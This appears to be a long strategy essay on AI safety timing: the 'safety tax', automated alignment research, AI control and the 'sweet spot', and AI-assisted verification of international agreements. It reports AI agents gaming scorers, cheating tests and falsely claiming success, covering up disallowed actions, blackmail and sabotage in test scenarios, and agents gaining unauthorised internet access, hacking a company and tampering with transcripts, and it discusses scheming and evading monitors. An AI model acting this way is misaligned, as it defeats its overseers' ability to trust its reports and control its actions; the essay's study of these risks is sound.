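The record supports the point about capability better than the point about adoption. AI learned to do important work before any explosion, but four years after ChatGPT's launch its effect on economy-wide productivity still appears small. A decade is too long if the explosion starts in 2028, which is possible on the faster trend in AI's time horizon. If productivity grows at 2.4% a year, workers will produce only about 5% more per hour in two years. A turbocharged economy would come first only if firms adopted AI much faster or the explosion started later. Epistemics first is easier to reach quickly, because AI advice could matter a great deal even if only a few officials, negotiators and company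 leaders used it well.

Someone who thinks the silent path is unlikely could still accept the argument from leverage. Suppose the silent path has a 25% chance, work designed for it is useless on the other paths, and work designed for the other paths is useless on it. Focusing on the silent path is then better only if effort has more than three times as much leverage there, because the other paths are three times as likely. Now suppose that work designed for the silent path is half as useful on the other paths as work designed for them. This seems plausible for some alignment research, since misaligned AI is a danger on every path. The threshold then falls from three times as much leverage to 1.5 times.

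Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) roughly estimates leverage in worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The 2027 world is close to the silent path because few industries outside software have adopted AI widely and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. The risk of AI takeover is higher in that world and fewer people are working on it, so a capable researcher could reduce it by more. But there is also less time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem.

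The future may also be worth less in the 2027 world even if humanity avoids AI takeover, mainly because a handful of people are more likely to gain extreme power. In the earlier notation, preventing takeover is worth *V* × Δ*p*, and Forethought estimates that *V* is 30–50% higher in the 2035 world than in the 2027 one. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

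Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it takes time to turn money into good projects. If the explosion is later and slower, funders might also pay for large numbers of controllable AIs to do safety research. Work to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover probably has the most leverage if the explosion is more than ten years away.

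This is a rough research note, and its figures for the value of the future are guesses. It deliberately leaves out how likely each date is. The date of an explosion also doesn't reliably indicate its path, since an explosion in 2035 could follow a quiet decade. If the silent path has a 25% chance and work aimed at it is half as useful elsewhere, a researcher would have to cut risk by about twice as much there as on the other paths. Some alignment specialists may be able to do that, but it would be hard for the field as a whole.

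Forethought also argues that today's silent-path proposals often seem underwhelming, though it admits this is subjective. Its argument about the division of labour is better. Only people alive before the first big change can influence it, while people who live through it can work on later changes with more attention from others and much more AI help. But this assumes that some time passes between the changes. On the silent path, the explosion is the first big change, so there is no later period in which to work on alignment.

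### If early changes make today's plans obsolete

Lizka warns that if earlier AI systems transform the world, most of the preparation people do now could end up nearly worthless, and concludes that more people should study which changes will come first and try to influence them. But expecting large early changes can also be a reason to choose technical alignment research. Policy work often depends on who holds office, which companies lead and what voters care about, and an economy sped up by AI could change all three. Years spent winning over today's regulators might then achieve nothing, while a reliable test for hidden aims in a neural network would be just as useful to the next government.

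Technical work can become obsolete too. In Forethought's 2035 scenario, developers may have reached the limits of today's approach to building AI, and other companies may have overtaken the current leaders. A test designed for today's language models might not work on whatever replaces them.

Policy work also varies in how long it lasts. A good relationship with a minister ends when the minister leaves, but a detailed plan for inspecting data centres remains available until somebody wants it. Demand for such plans can appear suddenly. Forethought notes that in 2020 many Western countries went from finding lockdowns unthinkable to treating them as normal within a few months. Demand could also fall if years of useful AI without a disaster make warnings sound foolish. The risk of obsolescence is therefore a reason to prefer work, whether technical or policy, that doesn't depend on particular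 people, companies or model designs.

### Changing the order

People can also try to change which effects come first through differential development, which means speeding up helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones. Forethought considers the silent path unusually dangerous because people would face superintelligence without AI tools for coordination or well-tested ways of automating safety work. If that path is likely but avoidable, speeding up other uses of AI makes sense, preferably ones that contribute little to progress towards superintelligence.

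A general economic boom may not meet that condition. Higher output pays for more AI research, one of the feedback loops in the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, so rushing AI into every industry could make the explosion happen sooner. The case is stronger for tools that directly improve judgement, agreements or safety research.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes several ways to speed up the development of such tools. Developers can collect the data the tools need. A system meant to warn leaders about bad decisions could learn from a collection of past mistakes, and researchers could save their working notes and conversations so that AI can later learn to do their kind of research. Developers can also build tests that score performance automatically. AlphaGo could improve by playing against itself because every game of Go had a clear winner, but someone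 would have to design a score for a negotiation tool. Another option is to improve an existing model for a particular job, for example with additional training or with software that guides it through the steps. This may be worthwhile even if the next model makes the improvement unnecessary, provided it helps at a critical time.

Computing power becomes more important as AI takes over research, because whoever allocates the chips decides which problems get the most work. Supporters of a helpful tool could ask AI companies or governments to commit computing power to it in advance. The remaining methods are to build an interface that busy people can use and a brand they trust, protect users' privacy, and prepare institutions to use the tool as soon as it works.

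Events in 2026 suggest that adoption is now a bigger obstacle than capability for many uses, since most firms barely use models that can already do a lot. The difficulty of scoring answers may still hold back AI's progress in negotiation and strategic advice. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, but a computer can't check a diplomatic proposal that way.

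Anyone can start on most of these methods alone, while delaying a dangerous capability usually requires broad agreement. Forethought suggests, without deriving the figure from data, that about 30% of people working to prevent existential catastrophes should already focus on helpful AI applications. This work also carries risks. A test for long research projects could help developers automate AI research as easily as safety research, and tools for making binding commitments could help a small group threaten everyone else.

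Nobody is likely to bring an important application forward by decades, because companies will eventually build most things that people will pay for. Outside effort might speed up the most profitable tools by only weeks or months. Forethought thinks the speedup could be many months or even years for tools that face weak commercial demand or other obstacles.

A few months matter most when a safeguard would otherwise arrive just after the danger it protects against. Suppose AI that can help design a pathogen arrives four months before AI that can reliably detect new outbreaks. Speeding up detection by six months would close the gap, and speeding it up by three would leave the world exposed for one month instead of four. If the gap were two years, the six-month gain would still leave 18 months of exposure. When a danger could strike at any time, as an engineered pandemic could, each month of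 exposure removed lowers the risk. But a safeguard against AI takeover is useless if it arrives after the AI has seized control, whether by a month or a year.

Delays of a few months also matter more when AI is improving fast. METR's time horizon has recently doubled about every three months, so a tool built on six-month-old models can handle tasks only about a quarter as long as the newest models can. If an explosion made progress ten times faster, a three-month delay would leave a tool as far behind as a delay of two and a half years would at today's pace.

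Better technology saves no time if the intended users aren't ready for it. A ministry that takes two years to approve new software would have to start the approval well before the tool is good enough to use, and getting a better model six months earlier would not help.

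## Using AI for safety research while AI speeds up its own development

An AI company doesn't need government approval to use its newest model for safety research, and it can start as soon as the model finishes training. But the same model speeds up the company's work on more capable AI. Safety research will fall behind unless AI speeds it up about as much.

### The safety tax

The safety tax is the share of effort a developer must spend on safety to develop AI of a given power safely. AI can change this share by doing research, which most technologies, such as nuclear reactors, can't do. AI will probably end up doing most of the work on both capabilities and safety. The tax rises if AI gets good at capability research first, and falls if it gets good at safety research first.

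Suppose each unit of capability work calls for *k* units of safety work. A developer spends a share *s* of its effort on safety and the rest on capabilities. AI multiplies what a given effort achieves by *m* in safety and by *c* in capabilities. Safety work keeps up if *ms* is at least *kc*(1 − *s*), so the safety share must be at least

*s* = *kc* / (*m* + *kc*).

With *k* = 0.1, the tax comes out as follows.

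| Capability work multiplied by (*c*) | Safety work multiplied by (*m*) | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 9% |
| 10 | 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 30 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 91% |

Only the ratio of *c* to *m* matters, so a tenfold speed-up of everything does not change the tax. If a developer has promised to devote 20% of its effort to safety, that share is enough only as long as AI helps capability research no more than 2.5 times as much as it helps safety research.

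A developer can also reach the required share by doing less capability work. If the required share is 33%, a developer doing 10 units of safety work and 90 of capability work can reach it by cutting capability work to 20 units. This would put the developer at less of a disadvantage if agreements also held back its rivals.

The formula leaves out several things. It treats *k* as fixed, although stronger AI may need more safety work or less. It assumes extra effort can make up for lost time, but observing how a model behaves over months of use takes months. It also covers only one developer. If that developer publishes a safety method, everyone's tax falls, but a careless rival can cause a disaster whatever share the others devote to safety. Finally, *m* should count only sound research, because even a large number of papers would lower the real *m* if they wrongly concluded that a model was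 safe.

### When the tax is likely to be highest

The tax plausibly peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence, when AI is clearly but not yet overwhelmingly better than the best people at research and planning.

Part of the case is that AI of roughly human ability has few ways to cause a permanent catastrophe. It would need money and allies to become an independent power, and an enormous number of chips to build its own successors. It could instead try to steer research from inside an AI company, but the company controls the hardware and can look for this behaviour.

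This assumes that AI reaches human level at most things at about the same time, but AI is already ahead of people in mathematics and not in debugging. An AI with ordinary judgement and exceptional hacking skills would have more options than a typical human-level AI. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude and other AI systems had already directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents were nowhere near a takeover, but the safety tax on today's systems is clearly above zero. An AI that helps to align its successor could also do lasting harm even if it never had the power to take over.

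At the other end, strong superintelligence might take little work to make safe because earlier AI would have worked out the theory. There is presumably some way to build a mind that does useful work with little supervision, and enough research should find it. I find this more convincing as a description of what happens if things go well than as a forecast. A new kind of AI could make the old methods useless. Checking AI systems could also get harder as they improve. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

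The best reason to expect a peak in the middle concerns the ratio of *c* to *m*. While people do most of the automating, no field can get far ahead of the others. Once AI is good enough to automate any kind of research, the balance depends mostly on how developers divide their chips. Between those points, AI might be superhuman in some fields and of little use in others. This unevenness alone could favour safety as easily as capabilities, but capability research usually has clearer scores to train on, and some safety research needs good judgement about questions that nobody can yet test.

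In a fast explosion, the period when the safety tax is highest could last only a few months. A developer that waited until then to start hiring safety staff and building tests would have almost nothing ready in time.

### Two feedback loops and a sweet spot

In the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes the contest between capabilities and safety as two feedback loops. The capabilities loop drives an intelligence explosion. In the safety loop, people improve their safety methods with AI they can already use safely. The better methods let them safely use more capable AI, which they use to improve the methods further. The safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or help people restrain it.

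AI could strengthen the safety loop by improving alignment methods, estimating risks more accurately, or making it easier to hold back development. Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important use. The goal would be AI that safely does this research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence could do that, so building an automated researcher can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and Carlsmith thinks it is much easier. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build the automated researcher first and then have far more help with the rest.

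Some critics deny that there is a safety loop. They see no reason to think AI will be as useful for safety as for capabilities, or that safety requires less work than capabilities do. Companies also have stronger incentives to improve capabilities than safety. On this view, each advance widens the gap, and only a halt to capabilities work would let safety catch up.

The critics are right that the loops aren't symmetrical. Capability research directly produces better researchers, while safety research only makes it safe to use them. Carlsmith accepts that the safety loop stalls if people stop making AI more capable. But safety research needs to outpace capability research only if that is necessary to keep *m* high enough for developers to meet the tax.

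A company might have AI that can do three million researcher-years of work each year, with every copy thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Giving a fifth of this labour to alignment would provide the equivalent of 12,000 researchers who each do more than eight years of work in two months. That could be enough even if the other four fifths goes to capability research. Critics reply that the calculation assumes what it needs to show, because it starts with AI researchers that people can already trust on open-ended work. I think the real disagreement is about whether anything like today's methods can produce such researchers, since both sides can accept that 12,000 trustworthy experts would help enormously.

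Carlsmith calls the best time to use AI for safety research the "sweet spot", when AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken. Better security would widen the sweet spot, because a more capable AI would still be unable to take over. Carlsmith calls the next stage the "spicy zone", when AI could disempower people and they depend on it choosing not to.

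If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, a pause during the sweet spot may do more good than an earlier one because researchers could use much better AI. But Carlsmith doubts that slowing down early leaves less time to slow down later. An early agreement could build the habits and inspection systems that make a later one possible. There is also good reason to distrust a company that develops AI as fast as it can while promising to slow down at the last moment.

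The speed of the explosion determines how long people will have AI that is very useful for safety research but not yet dangerous. A period that would last two years at today's pace of progress would last about ten weeks if progress were ten times faster. AI might also become dangerous before it becomes very useful, in which case there would be no such period.

### Objections to relying on AI help

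People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, but Carlsmith argues that much of this research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of judging. For example, they can test whether a new training method makes a model lie less, and they can test the predictions of a proposed explanation. Companies that want AI to do biology or design products have to solve many of the same evaluation problems, so there will be money for solving them.

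Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, such as identifying a danger that no existing system poses or deciding whether a whole strategy makes sense. People often have little besides thought and argument to judge such work by, and experts can disagree for decades. Carlsmith suggests automating experimental research first and using it to improve the ways of checking conceptual work. For example, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on whether debates between two AIs help a human judge reach the right answer. I think this order makes sense, but it works only if the first automated researchers can be made trustworthy without a conceptual breakthrough. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can.

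A power-seeking AI might also scheme, covertly pursuing its own goal by sabotaging safety research while doing good work on capabilities. Carlsmith thinks the first AIs that are capable researchers may not scheme, especially if they arrive soon and resemble current models. Developers could also give them short, limited tasks that don't require long-term goals. If some AIs might still be scheming, developers could use them only for results that humans can check very thoroughly, and restrict their access to anything dangerous. Carlsmith regards this as a frightening last resort that should end as soon as the research makes it possible to rule out scheming.

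Others object that AI able to help enough could already take over. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who call it an "ordering error" to rely on AI for alignment before solving alignment. MIRI's leaders went further in early 2024 and held that people should first enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers, which would probably require a very long pause. Carlsmith's answer to the ordering problem is the sweet spot, a hoped-for period when AI can help enough but can't yet take over. Nobody has shown that such a period exists.

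The practical obstacles seem just as serious. Capability research might be easier to automate than safety research, a company might give safety too few chips, or there might not be enough time. Alignment has few experts and few examples of excellent work to train AIs on. Some experiments may also be expensive. If ordinary training on internet text turns out to produce schemers, researchers might have to train many large models from scratch to find an alternative. Carlsmith has no clever answer and says people will simply have to put in the effort and make the time.

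### What automated researchers have done so far

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) was the first substantial test. It gave AI agents the open alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, much as people may one day have to supervise AI smarter than themselves. In the main experiment, the models judged which of two chat replies was better. A method's score is the share it closes of the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach with perfect training labels. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

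Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 within five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent could propose ideas, write code, train models and read the others' findings. The agents did better when the researchers gave each one a different broad direction. Otherwise, most soon converged on the same few ideas.

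The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 makes the agents look better than they were. They had the human-tuned methods to start from, and they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some cheated by changing one answer, resubmitting, and learning the correct label from whether the score went up. Others trained many copies of a model with different random numbers and kept the one that happened to score best. In a separate coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made the weak model's help unnecessary. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks.

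The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another promising one failed on coding. These tests used small models. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by only half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they had not drawn out the larger model's knowledge well enough.

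In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) covered a wider range of problems. Each team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one of ten failures, including deception, flattery and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For every failure, the top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

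Chen and colleagues also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours to propose ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. This isn't a fair contest between people and AI, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts. It does show how much an agent gains from making so many attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips for training, while the researchers earned $150.

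The winning methods may have made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check would usually miss a drop of less than about 11 points. With the winning methods, scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and on five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. Each drop was small enough to be due to chance, but chance alone would be unlikely to lower all ten scores.

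A final experiment more closely resembled an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI would help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model, which had Anthropic's full training. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 training examples, but it was optimizing for that same audit. A later version of the paper, more modestly titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), warns that the gains might not survive extensive further training on other tasks.

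These experiments show that AI can already do useful alignment research when it has a good score to improve. So the work that AI automates early includes some safety research, not just capabilities research. A developer might soon have a very high *m* for reducing known failures but an *m* close to 1 for discovering new ones.

### Errors that nobody notices

An automated safety programme could fail even if no AI tries to sabotage it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that such a programme could produce a convincing but false assurance that the next model is safe. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They are concerned about tasks that have no clear test of success and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding what a laboratory test implies about a far more capable AI in the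 real world.

Evidence from several safety tests is hard to combine when the tests may fail for the same reason. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it once in a thousand cases, but if they always fail together, all three will miss it once in ten. AIs that do research could make this problem worse, because copies of one model tend to share blind spots. They could also produce so many studies that nobody notices how many rest on the same assumption.

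People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI can also make mistakes that a person wouldn't think to check for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Most sciences recover from errors because later experiments expose them, but an error in alignment research could go unnoticed until a dangerous AI is released.

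Current models already show signs of the problem. Bowkis and colleagues report that on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI write-ups that convinced reviewers of achievements that weren't real. In a few cases, the reviewer had been told to look for exactly the kind of cheating that had occurred.

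Limits on verification can change the safety tax a great deal. Suppose AI multiplies capability research by 10 and the output of safety papers by 30, so that the tax appears to be 3%. If people can verify only a fifth of the safety results and can't rely on the rest, the true multiplier for safety research, *m*, is 6 and the tax is 14%. A developer that relied on the 3% figure would spend less than a quarter of what it needed to on safety.

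### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Automated research on known failures is much more useful if fixing them also prevents unknown ones. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) found that whether it does depends heavily on the kind of training. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the paper's fictional situations, in which an AI could get what it wanted by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

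Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations similar to those in the test. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. But the model remained prone to misbehaviour in other kinds of situation, so the better score mainly made its problems harder to see.

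A very different set of examples, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, reduced misbehaviour on the original test just as much with about 1/28 of the data. These examples also improved the model's behaviour more on a broader assessment. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably, also helped. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models can learn different values from identical alignment training if they were previously trained on different documents about how they should behave.

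An automated researcher that tries to raise one score could easily produce only a narrow fix. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed against a single benchmark did not generalise, so they gave their agents three to five. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's own training also often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results from May show that broader improvement is possible, but developers can't yet rely on it.

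### Which human work gains value

Cheap AI labour makes some of today's alignment work less valuable. A person who spends a year trying variations of known training methods against public benchmarks is doing work that agents can do for a few dollars an hour. The work still has some value because somebody has to make the methods succeed in large models, but it is a poor choice for someone who could do something else, and it will become a worse one as agents improve.

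Choosing specific ideas for the agents to try may not be a good alternative. When Chen and colleagues gave agents starting ideas from experienced researchers, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own. Broad directions did help the agents in the earlier experiment by Wen and colleagues, which used an older model and a different problem. People seem to add more by deciding which problem to work on and what would count as solving it. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck.

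The safety tax formula shows why removing such a bottleneck is so valuable. If people have to do 10% of safety research themselves, AI can make safety research at most ten times as fast, however many copies run. With capability research 100 times as fast and *k* = 0.1, the tax is at least 50%. Better checking methods that cut the human share to 5% would lower that minimum to 33%, while doubling the number of AI researchers would barely lower it.

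Human researchers could therefore do a lot of good by creating tests that agents can't game and keeping some of them secret, by learning which results on small models hold for large ones, and by finding out when several pieces of evidence share the same flaw. Interpretability may help catch misbehaviour that leaves no trace in a model's written reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has already shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months.

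A fast explosion makes it more urgent to start using AI for safety research early. If a new model came out every three months, two would arrive in the six months it might take to validate a test. In a slower explosion, researchers could use each model to improve the tests for the next, and could leave more of the work until better AI is available. Either way, people need to be able to check the first AIs they trust with important safety work. If those AIs are already scheming, people can't rely on them to check their successors.

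## Using AI to reach and verify agreements

A developer that doubts its next model is safe can slow down on its own, but the danger remains if its rivals carry on. Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to describe a developer that is ahead using its advantage for safety, and warns that the lead may not provide much time if everyone is racing. An agreement could give all developers more time at once.

For an agreement to work, governments have to recognise a shared danger, find terms they prefer to racing, commit to them, check that others comply, and respond when they don't. AI could speed up parts of every step, but it can help much less with the parts that need new hardware, inspectors, laws or political will. Those parts determine how early the work has to start.

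### Recognising a shared danger

Carlsmith thinks the race to build superintelligence may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe it. In a stag hunt, each side wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Carlsmith's example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

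To turn this into a game, suppose your government values a future it leads at 1, a future the rival leads at 0.5, a shared future at 0.75 and extinction at zero. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The expected values for your country are then:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Your government's best response is to match its rival, whether the rival rushes or goes slowly. With these numbers, it should go slowly if it thinks the rival is more than 46% likely to do the same. Verification could therefore change its decision without changing its goals.

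The result depends on how dangerous the government thinks AI is. If it puts the risk of extinction at 10% when anyone rushes and zero when nobody does, rushing alone is worth 0.90 and mutual restraint only 0.75. This is now a true prisoner's dilemma, because rushing is better whatever the rival does, even though both countries would do better if neither rushed than if both did. A government that puts the risk even lower may not want a deal at all.

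AI could help by producing better evidence, for example by running thousands of tests that scientists in both countries can repeat. Forethought suggests that AI forecasters with strong records could bring rivals' expectations closer together. But leaders still have to accept the evidence and act on it. Carlsmith considers political will the main bottleneck, and expects it could change quickly once AI affects more people's lives.

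### Finding terms and committing to them

Negotiators often miss deals that would benefit everyone, especially when they have little time, many parties to satisfy or secrets to protect. Forethought proposes AI tools that search many possible agreements and estimate what different coalitions would think of each. An AI could also process confidential information without passing it on. For instance, two governments could each tell it the strictest limit on computing power they would accept, and the AI would report only whether any limit suits both.

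AI would have many possible agreements to search through. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) lists choices that governments would have to make, including which stages of AI development to regulate, how certain they need to be that others comply, how much older hardware to exempt, and where to put the computers that do the checking. Having so many choices slows human negotiators, but it also makes it more likely that some combination is acceptable to everyone.

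The evidence that AI can mediate comes from disputes much easier than those between rival states. In Google DeepMind's 2024 "Habermas Machine" experiment, an AI combined the opinions of each small group of participants in Britain into a shared statement, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by human mediators 56% of the time. But they were discussing public policy, with no military secrets to hide and no agreement to enforce. The result supports using AI to draft text that several parties can accept, but provides little evidence about whether rival states would trust an AI with their real negotiating limits.

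AI can do less to speed up commitment. A president may need legislation and money from Congress, and courts may have to rule on what the government can demand of private companies. AI could draft the bill quickly, but legislators would still have to pass it.

### Checking whether others comply

Researchers have studied verification in more detail than any other step. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) divides it into four tasks for rules on large-scale AI, meaning work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors have to confirm that a country did the computing it declared, that this computing followed the rules, that its known data centres did no undeclared computing, and that it has no hidden data centres.

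A country that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in each of the first three tasks but only 30% of hidden data centres, they would catch a careful cheat about 30% of the time, even with an excellent AI auditor for declared models.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify agreements. Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Two use separate devices in data centres, one to copy a sample of the data passing between chips and the other to measure things like power use. The last uses security features inside the AI chips. The two studies give very different lead times for these methods.

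| Method | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable at short notice |
| Separate devices in data centres | Perhaps as little as several months of focused work |
| Full checks on rules for data-centre computing | A few years of serious effort |
| New security features inside AI chips | Several years before enough new chips are in use |

Harack and colleagues judge that states couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort, and probably sooner. Their estimate assumes that developers can spread training over many small data centres and that militaries use AI for secret work, so verification might take less effort in an easier case.

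The scheme relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that bind a country to a piece of data without revealing it. Hardware in the country's data centre would record such a string for each model and dataset. The country would later send the encrypted data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and guarded together. Computers there would confirm that the data matched the string, test whether the work followed the rules, and release only the result, so neither side would see the other's models.

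The separate devices would probably take at least several months. Baker and colleagues point out that the strongest versions require manufacturers to redesign equipment next to the chips, and that precise measurements might require a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. Coarser measurements need fewer devices but can miss small violations. Relying on the chips' own security is riskier. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. If four million AI chips turned out to be insecure, replacing them at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

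AI could help with the design work and do some of the inspecting. Operators can wipe an AI inspector's memory after it sees secret code, whereas a human inspector would remember it. An AI could also invent new tests in response to what it finds, which a fixed program can't do.

But both sides would have to trust that AI, and recent AI behaviour gives them reason not to. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission, hacked the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. An AI inspector that behaved like this would be worse than no inspector, so progress in alignment would make AI more useful for verification. Work on alignment and work on verification are therefore partly complementary.

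Automation also weakens the methods that are available soonest. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Any of them might have reported a serious violation. If AI does most of the work, a secret project needs fewer people and has fewer potential whistleblowers. Developers could train the AIs doing the research to report violations, but a government planning to cheat would try to remove that training. The people who removed it would at least know about the plan.

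Much of the remaining work is engineering that could start now, but few people have started it. According to Baker and colleagues, most of the problems they list were receiving little or no attention in early 2025. Funders gave $4.1 million in 2024 for one family of verification hardware and expected to give another $2–10 million for related work in 2025. In a field this small, one additional capable engineer could plausibly make a large difference if governments eventually want the product.

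### Enforcement and the limits of a pause

Once inspectors find a violation, other countries could restrict chip exports, impose sanctions, or attack the offending data centre with cyberweapons or missiles. AI could help identify the violation and plan a response, but leaders would still have to accept the cost and the risk of war. Chips that block forbidden work would enforce the rules automatically. They would also give great power to whoever controls the permissions, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

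No limit on computing power works forever, because better algorithms let developers do the same work with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% would need about four and a half years. Progress should slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working with fewer chips. But if the secret project had AI researchers that improved its algorithms ten times faster than the estimated rate, the project with 10% would catch up in less than three months.

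Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could prevent dangerous development for at least a few years, but probably not for decades. Those years might be the most valuable, because researchers would make the easiest progress on alignment then.

Delay is also risky if an aligned superintelligence would prevent other catastrophes, because humanity remains exposed to them while it waits. Carlsmith uses a 0.1% annual risk of existential catastrophe from sources other than AI, and a 0.75% annual chance of death for the average person. On these figures, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight one gives to people alive today. That is easy at first if the risk starts at 20%, but hard if it has already fallen to 1% and research has stalled. The case for delay also weakens if existing AI makes engineered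 pandemics more likely in the meantime.

Rivals that agree to a pause also need a way to end it. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods and approve its next model. An international regulator would employ people from rival states, and each government would expect its rivals' nationals to pass its secrets home. Leaked secrets could help hidden projects catch up. Stopping everyone is simpler to administer, but it prevents the alignment experiments on more capable models that the pause was supposed to allow. Carlsmith counts this problem among the most serious obstacles to cooperation between rivals, and hopes that AI-assisted evaluation or more neutral inspectors could help.

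### The timing condition

AI tools for coordination reduce the risk of AI takeover only if governments adopt them, and the resulting agreement takes effect, before the most dangerous stage. That is plausibly mild to moderate superintelligence, when the safety tax is highest. Let *a* be the time until AI is good enough to help, *b* the time officials need to adopt it, *n* the time for negotiation and ratification, and *v* the time to install whatever verification isn't ready when they sign. If the dangerous stage is *D* away, the condition is

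*a* + *b* + *n* + *v* < *D*.

Suppose good tools already exist, adoption takes six months, negotiation takes a year and installation takes another six months. Suppose also that this work begins at the start of an intelligence explosion with *r* = 1.5, when software efficiency is tripling each year. When the agreement takes effect two years later, AI progress will be nearly four times as fast as at the start, and software will be about 50 times more efficient. That efficiency gain would take 3.6 years at the original pace.

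AI helps a lot if it cuts negotiation from twelve months to two, because the agreement then takes effect after 14 months, before progress has doubled in speed. But if the parties insist on new chips that take three years to spread, the agreement takes effect after 44 months even with the faster negotiation, while progress reaches ten times its starting speed after only 30 months. If AI research is already going five times faster when talks begin, only about three months remain, which is too short even for the devices that Harack and colleagues think could be ready soonest.

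If the early period before the explosion lasted five years, however, governments could finish the 44-month plan, or try the two-year plan, fail, and try again. Preparing early helps in the same way as a longer *D*. Engineers who build and test the devices before anyone signs a treaty reduce *v*, and officials who practise with AI negotiators on trade disputes reduce *b*.

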